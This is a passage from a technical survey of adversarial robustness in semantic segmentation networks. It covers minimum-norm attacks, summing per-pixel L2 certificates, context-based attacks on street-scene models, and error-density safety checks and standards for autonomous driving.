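The last network became more robust but lost about nine percentage points of ordinary accuracy. ALMA prox lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 82.05%. Croce and colleagues likewise found that their attacks, adapted to search for the smallest perturbation, beat ALMA prox by a large margin on robust models. The perturbation norms that ALMA prox finds for such models may therefore be far above the true minimum.

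These ensembles choose one attack per image, which is right for estimating A but discards information about single pixels. If one attack changes the left half of an image and another changes the right half, the best single attack changes 50% of the pixels, yet every pixel has a radius within the size limit. Recording which pixels each attack changed and combining the lists would take almost no extra work.

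### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all of the 76 models in the 2025 benchmark failed, but its perturbation limit was more than 30 times the median perturbation that ALMA prox needed for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes. The benchmark therefore can't show which of these models have the smallest radii.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2025) tested networks trained on images in which some segments had a different visual style. Under attack, the accuracy of the SegFormer models trained this way fell to roughly 80% of its unperturbed Cityscapes value, then hardly changed as the attack's size limit grew. This may reflect real robustness, but accuracy would also level off if the attack's search got stuck, and ALMA prox needed only 0.33 grey levels to break an ordinary SegFormer. A minimum-norm attack on the restyled models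 would help decide between the two explanations.

Newer attacks continue to change how much each pixel counts. The 2026 attack by Matyasko and colleagues adapts the weighting of the gradients. EroSeg first selects pixels that the network classifies with low confidence, then spreads the perturbation to more confident ones to disrupt the scene's consistency. Song and colleagues, who developed EroSeg, report that it is stronger than existing attacks and that training on its perturbed images makes networks more robust. The spreading step relies on the context that pixels share, which a list of separate radii doesn't capture.

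None of these evaluations measures the smallest joint perturbation for a large general-purpose model such as DINOv3 with a linear segmentation layer. Such models are trained on far more data than the networks attacked with ALMA prox, but that alone is no reason to assume their radii are larger.

### Adding up certificates

Certificates can give an upper limit on how many pixels one perturbation changes. The simplest limit is the number of pixels whose certificates don't exceed the perturbation's size. Massena and colleagues get a tighter limit in L2 because their certificates all come from one Lipschitz constant for the scores of all the pixels together.

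Let Rᵢ be the L2 certificate of pixel i, which is its margin divided by √2 × L. Changing this pixel's class requires its scores to change by at least L × Rᵢ in the L2 norm. A perturbation of size ε can change the list of all scores by at most L × ε. Different pixels have different entries in this list, so their squared changes add up. The pixels that change class must therefore satisfy

the sum of Rᵢ² ≤ ε².

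Finding the largest number of pixels that fit within this limit is a simple knapsack problem. Every pixel counts equally, so the solution is to sort the certificates and add their squares, smallest first, until the next one would exceed the limit. Pixels that are already wrong have a certificate of zero and add nothing to the sum.

Suppose four correctly classified pixels have certificates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, and the perturbation has size 0.3. The capacity is then 0.3² = 0.09.

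| Certificate | Square | Running total | Fits in L2? | Fits in the L-infinity version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2725 | no | no |

At most two pixels can change class in L2, although three certificates are below 0.3. The running total also implies that changing the class of three pixels requires a perturbation of at least √0.1125, or about 0.34.

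The last column treats the same four numbers as L-infinity certificates from a single L-infinity constant. The norm of the score changes is then the largest change instead of the root of a sum, so a change at one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Every pixel with a certificate of at most 0.3 could change, so the limit is three pixels. For L-infinity, this method therefore gives no better limit than counting certificates one by one.

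The L2 sum becomes very strict when it covers many pixels. If 10,000 correct pixels have certificates whose L2 sum is at most 0.1, the root mean square of those certificates is at most 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001.

The sum of squared radii doesn't hold for true radii. Suppose two pixels both have a margin of 0.2, and raising one shared input value by t lowers the predicted class's score by t and raises the rival's by t at both pixels. Both margins are then 0.2 − 2t, so both radii are 0.1. A single perturbation of size 0.1 reduces both margins to zero, but adding the squared radii and taking the square root gives √0.02, or about 0.14, which is too large.

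The certificates of Massena and colleagues avoid this error because L accounts for both pixels. The four scores each move by t, so their combined change is 2t and L is 2. Each certificate is 0.2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.071, and the two squares add up to exactly 0.1². If we computed a separate Lipschitz constant for each pixel, it would be √2, and each certificate would equal the true radius of 0.1. These certificates would be valid for each pixel alone, but their squares couldn't be added. In general, we also can't add the squares of certificates from smoothing or from a verifier that treats each pixel separately, so for those we have to go back to counting.

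Even with a global constant, the sum can be too pessimistic. If the second pixel responded to the shared input in the opposite direction, L and both certificates would stay the same, and the sum would still allow both pixels to change at size 0.1, although only one of them could. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their bound includes score changes that no perturbation of the image can produce.

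The method also extends to intersection over union, where an attack can remove correct pixels of a class or add false ones. On Cityscapes, the guaranteed score for the person class fell from 47.37% without a perturbation to 31.76% at an L2 size of 0.01 and 3.83% at 0.1. These scores are worst-case limits, so actual attacks of the same size may do much less damage. Computing each guarantee took about 8 milliseconds per image.

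## Which pixels change class most easily, and does one pixel matter for safety?

Whole-image measures count how many pixels can change class but do not record where they are. Location matters because a group of wrong pixels on a pedestrian is far more dangerous than the same number scattered over the sky.

### Where the weak pixels lie

No maps of L-infinity radii have been published, so the evidence on which pixels change class most easily comes from other measurements. SegCertify, a smoothing method, abstains on a pixel when random noise changes its class too often. Fischer and colleagues show a street scene in which the abstentions lie where several classes meet. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports the same pattern as a first impression from its own images. To examine it, the paper separates boundary pixels, where the true label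 changes in the immediate surroundings, from the rest.

The abstention rate also varies between datasets. With the same settings, SegCertify abstained on 7% of pixels in Cityscapes and 13% in Pascal Context, a set of photographs with 59 foreground classes. With more noise and a stricter threshold, it abstained on 20% and 61%. The network was much less accurate on Pascal Context, so the gap may be due as much to a weaker network as to more complicated scenes.

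Qu and colleagues mapped their certified radii for one Pascal VOC photograph and found that pixels with small radii form groups. They attribute this to weak neighbours easily affecting each other. However, their default settings average the network's output over only eight noisy copies of the image, with noise of about a quarter of a grey level. Noise this faint probably changes the output very little, so the map may be close to a map of the network's confidence.

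The attack by Song and colleagues also selects pixels by confidence, starting with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. They state that pixels near boundaries, in complex textures and on small objects are easier to change than pixels in large uniform backgrounds, but they don't measure how vulnerability changes with distance from an edge. Low confidence means a small margin but not necessarily a small radius, so neither study establishes where the smallest L-infinity radii are.

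Halmosi and colleagues give better numbers for foreground objects. They attacked Pascal VOC images with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels and measured accuracy with and without the background, which makes up 74% of the pixels.

| Network | Pixels counted | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, SegPGD-AT on perturbed images only | all | 79.1% | 46.2% | 58% |
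| Same network | foreground | 38.5% | 9.1% | 24% |
| UPerNet, trained from a robust classifier | all | 93.1% | 70.6% | 76% |
| Same network | foreground | 88.5% | 55.5% | 63% |

Both networks lost proportionally more accuracy on the foreground than on the background. The first network already had poor foreground accuracy before the attack, and Halmosi and colleagues conclude that it essentially learned to protect the background.

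They found a similar bias against small objects by averaging intersection over union in two ways. The usual way pools each class's pixels over all images, so large objects dominate. The other computes a score for each image first, which gives small objects more influence. For a smaller version of the UPerNet model, the attack lowered the pooled score from 72.1% to 32.8% and the per-image score from 74.1% to 13.2%. In one pair of examples, the attack removed some small birds from the prediction, while much of a large bird remained.

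These were joint attacks, so they don't rank individual radii.

### Changes far from an object

The class of an easily changed pixel can also depend on parts of the image well outside its object. Nakka and Salzmann tested this in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* by changing only static parts of a street scene, such as road and buildings. They tried to give moving objects the class of the nearest background while keeping the classes of all other pixels the same.

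The test used 150 Cityscapes images, at 1,024 × 512 pixels, in which the moving objects covered at least 8% of the area. Each attack ran for up to 100 steps and stopped early once 90% of the target pixels had the chosen class. With changes of at most 2.55 grey levels, the attacks gave the chosen class to 85% of the target pixels in PSPNet and PSANet, but to only 29% in FCN, an early convolutional design. Limiting where the image may change cannot make the smallest class-changing perturbation smaller, so each pixel that changed class has a radius of at most 2.55 grey levels.

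Nakka and Salzmann then kept the changes at least a given distance from every moving object. The table shows the share of target pixels that the network assigned to the chosen class.

| Network | How it uses context | 0 pixels away | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | mostly local filters | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRNet | filters with gaps, which reach further | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
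| DANet | attention across positions | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | pooling over areas of several sizes | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

This test allowed perturbations of up to about 128 grey levels, which is a very loose limit. The distance results therefore show that a change this far away can influence a pixel, but not that a faint change would be enough.

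Pooling and attention widen a pixel's receptive field, so distant colour values can affect its margin. This usually helps the network, because a stretch of road makes a nearby car more plausible, but it also means that a perturbation to distant pixels can reduce the margin.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. Context seems to explain this sensitivity better than accuracy does, because DRNet was slightly less accurate than FCN (0.64 against 0.66 mean intersection over union) but more sensitive at every distance. Four of the five networks share a backbone, so the backbone is less likely to have caused the differences.

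The pattern was weaker in another test, which placed one fixed patch at the centre of every image. On Cityscapes, a patch covering 2.3% of the image changed the predicted class of 60% of pixels in PSANet and 4% in FCN. On Pascal VOC, a patch of the same relative size changed 8% in PSANet and 7% in FCN, and PSANet did clearly worse than FCN only with larger patches.

More recent work finds a similar long-range effect. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that a patch on a Cityscapes image can make a real-time network mislabel pixels outside the patch. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested patches whose effect depends on a separate trigger. Its attacks on segmentation succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three scenarios, including one where attacks on object detection did much worse. The paper attributes the difference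 to segmentation networks' use of surrounding pixels.

Context can also protect a pixel. *SegTrans* (2025) gives the example of a motorcycle and its rider. If a perturbation affects one, the network can use its association with the other to correct the prediction. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, Mask2Former, which restricts its attention with masks, was only marginally more robust than other models under one attack.

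Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether more context lowers the L-infinity radius overall. One comparison by Nakka and Salzmann suggests that it does. Their whole-image attacks had an average norm of 0.10 on FCN and 0.05 to 0.06 on PSPNet, PSANet and DANet, which use more context. The attacks misclassified between 82% and 92% of the pixels on each network. This is weak evidence because the attacks weren't designed to find the smallest norm.

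### Why one pixel rarely matters for safety

Cheng and colleagues proposed the single-pixel measure but argue in the same paper that sums and averages of pixel-level values are a poor guide to safety. No segmentation network classifies every pixel correctly, so none would meet a standard that treated every wrong pixel as dangerous.

Suppose a camera's image is 1,080 pixels high, and an object 10 metres tall fills that height at a distance of 50 metres. One pixel then covers 10/1,080 = 0.0093 metres, or about 0.93 cm, at that distance and about 0.46 cm at 25 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall would be about 184 pixels high at 50 metres, so one wrong pixel would hardly affect the pedestrian's outline.

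The estimate applies to surfaces that face the camera. A flat road appears at a shallow angle, so each pixel covers much more of the road's length. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, one pixel at 50 metres covers about 31 cm of road in the direction of travel. That is much shorter than a car, but a few rows of wrong pixels could move the apparent end of the free road by more than a metre.

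Cheng and colleagues then propose three principles:

- **Small clusters.** A wrong pixel or small cluster may not affect safety if the physical area it covers is small enough at the relevant distance.
- **Object borders.** A border pixel that takes the class on the other side of the border may not affect safety if the planning software keeps a large enough buffer around objects.
- **Critical regions.** Errors should count for more in regions that need special attention, such as the vehicle's planned path.

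They illustrate the principles with three images that each have five wrong pixels, so pixel accuracy is the same in all three. Scattered errors are the least serious, a cluster is worse, and a cluster in the vehicle's path is the worst.

### The error-density check

Cheng and colleagues turn these principles into a check that labels an image safe or unsafe. It first discards errors outside the critical region, then errors on the edges of objects in the true labels if the predicted class is among the true labels of the pixel or its eight neighbours. It then looks for dense clusters of the remaining errors, and labels the image unsafe if they make up at least a share α of some square window of at least a chosen size.

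Checking only the smallest window size isn't enough. Suppose α is 0.4 and the smallest window is 2 × 2 pixels. This grid has four errors:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Row 2 | right | right | right |
| Row 3 | wrong | right | wrong |

Each of the four 2 × 2 windows contains one error, a share of 1/4, so they all pass. The full 3 × 3 window contains four errors, a share of 4/9 or about 0.44, so it fails. This can happen because the small windows overlap: the correct centre pixel appears in all four, but each wrong corner appears in only one. If small windows could cover the larger one exactly without overlapping, the larger window's error share would be the average of theirs and couldn't exceed the highest.

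The check must therefore consider larger windows, but it can skip most sizes. Suppose an image has 10,000 errors and α is 0.5. Even if all the errors fitted into one 142 × 142 window, their share would be under 0.5, so no window of that size or larger can fail. The program then scans the image with a 141 × 141 window. If it finds at most 1,000 errors in any position, no smaller window can contain more than 1,000 either. A 45 × 45 window with that many errors would still pass, so the next size to scan is 44 × 44. The program continues until a window fails or it has ruled out every size down to the minimum.

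For their demonstration, Cheng and colleagues trained a small U-Net-style network on Cityscapes. They set the critical region to the bottom centre of the image (70% of its height and 60% of its width), the smallest window to 20 × 20 pixels and α to 0.5. One image with an accuracy of about 0.86 failed the check, while another with a lower accuracy of about 0.84 passed.

Two selected images can show that the check and pixel accuracy sometimes disagree, but not how often they do or which better predicts accidents. "Safe" means only that an image passed a check whose settings the researchers chose. All the errors occurred on unperturbed images, so the demonstration doesn't test the robustness measure. Cheng and colleagues say the check extends naturally to perturbations, since these simply add errors, but they give no formula or results.

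The settings can also hide serious errors. With a 20 × 20 window and α at 0.5, the check would pass an image in which a 9-pixel-wide pole had vanished, because the pole fills at most 45% of any window. For the camera in the earlier estimate, such a pole would be about 8 cm thick at 50 metres. Cheng and colleagues note that windows of other shapes could help with thin objects.

### Two images with the same radii

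Suppose two 12 × 12 pixel images each show a pedestrian covering 6 × 6 pixels, and the network classifies every pixel correctly. In both images, 16 weak pixels have a robustness radius of 0.5 grey levels and the other 128 pixels have a radius of 4. In image A, the weak pixels lie at every third row and column. In image B, they form a 4 × 4 block in the middle of the pedestrian. Suppose also that, in each image, a single perturbation of one grey level makes the network misclassify all 16 weak pixels. The whole image is critical, the smallest window is 4 × 4 and α is 0.5.

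| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius | 3.6 grey levels | 3.6 grey levels |
| Correct pixels made wrong at one grey level | 11% | 11% |
| Pedestrian pixels made wrong | at most 4 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| Highest error share in a 4 × 4 window | 25% | 100% |
| Result of the check | safe | unsafe |

A map of the radii can distinguish these images, although no statistic that uses only the list of radii can. A 4 × 4 window fails when at least eight of its 16 pixels are wrong, so it can't fail under a perturbation smaller than the eighth-smallest radius in it. In image A, no such window contains more than four weak pixels, so this bound is 4 grey levels everywhere, and larger windows give the same bound. In image B, the bound for the window on the pedestrian is only 0.5 grey levels.

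The pedestrian's size also matters. If the pedestrian in image B covered only the 4 × 4 weak block, 12 of the 16 pixels would be on the edge. If all 16 changed to the surrounding road class, the check would discard the 12 edge errors and count only four. The image would pass even though the pedestrian had vanished from the segmentation. This is worrying because small objects are often the easiest to attack.

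### Uses for single-pixel radii

The example suggests that single-pixel radii can be useful inputs to a regional measure, even if one pixel hardly matters and its radius is not a safety measure by itself. The window calculation gives a guarantee if it uses certificates, but not if it uses upper bounds from a search.

Massena and colleagues compute a regional guarantee of this kind in L2, using networks that limit how fast scores can change. One example is detecting polyps in images from inside the bowel, where the important error is missing polyp pixels. They guarantee that a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.1 can't make the network miss more than 61.2% of these pixels. The limit rises to 76.8% at 0.2 and 87.1% at 0.3. These guarantees are too weak to reassure a surgeon, although the true worst case may be much better. The network takes only about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast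 enough to use during a procedure.

Radii could also flag unreliable predictions while a system is running. Massena and colleagues' stability certificate needs no true labels. They use it to display a Cityscapes prediction with the less stable groups of pixels left blank. The user sets how many pixels in a group may change before the group counts as unstable.

SegCertify's abstentions can serve as a similar warning. In one Cityscapes test, the network trained on noisy images was 87% accurate. SegCertify abstained on 7% of the pixels and had a certified accuracy of 84%. If it had abstained on right and wrong predictions at the same rate, certified accuracy would have been about 81%. Fischer and colleagues conclude that abstentions generally fall on wrong predictions or on classes that the evaluation ignores.

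Flagging pixels with small radii misses predictions that are wrong but stable. In ordinary networks, nearly all radii are below one grey level, so a threshold of one grey level would flag almost the whole image. The flags would be informative only if the network were robust enough for its radii to differ at perturbation sizes that matter.

A detector can instead look for signs of an attack. Nakka and Salzmann trained one that uses the network's internal activations to score each pixel. It scored a fooled pixel as more suspicious than an unaffected one in 67% to 98% of random pairs, depending on the network and the attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest another kind of monitor, which would run their safety check on the road using other sensors in place of true labels.

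### Later safety metrics and standards

Later safety metrics have mostly developed the idea that some errors matter more than others, without using robustness radii. *IDD-AW* (2023), a dataset of driving scenes in bad weather, introduced Safe mIoU, a version of mean intersection over union that adds penalties for errors involving important classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. The penalty depends on how far apart the true and predicted classes are in a hierarchy. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, 2024) describes a contest whose main goal was to maximise this score. Unlike a radius, Safe mIoU measures errors that have occurred rather than how close a prediction is to changing.

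Metrics for other driving tasks follow the same approach. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines errors in object and lane detection into one safety score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates errors by the braking or steering they would require. On a standard driving dataset, its braking measure rated 70% to 84% of missed objects as safe, and its steering measure rated 98% to 99% of all errors as safe. These results support Cheng and colleagues' argument that raw error counts overstate risk, although they concern whole objects rather than pixels.

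A search of road-vehicle standards found no requirement to measure the smallest perturbation that changes a pixel's class. Cheng and colleagues note that a 2020 ISO technical report discusses the safety of deep neural networks, but its detailed example is 3D object detection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) addresses the risk of unsafe behaviour by the whole vehicle. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument, but ISO says the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A draft from August 2024 lists a section on metrics, measurements and thresholds, where a manufacturer could perhaps present robustness radii as evidence, but would still have to explain how a change at some pixels could affect the vehicle's behaviour.

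Outside the road-vehicle standards, ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 covers statistical measures of robustness and has a section on measuring adversarial robustness. A statistical measure could summarise the radii of many sampled pixels, but the two 12 × 12 images would get the same score unless the measure also included the pixels' positions.
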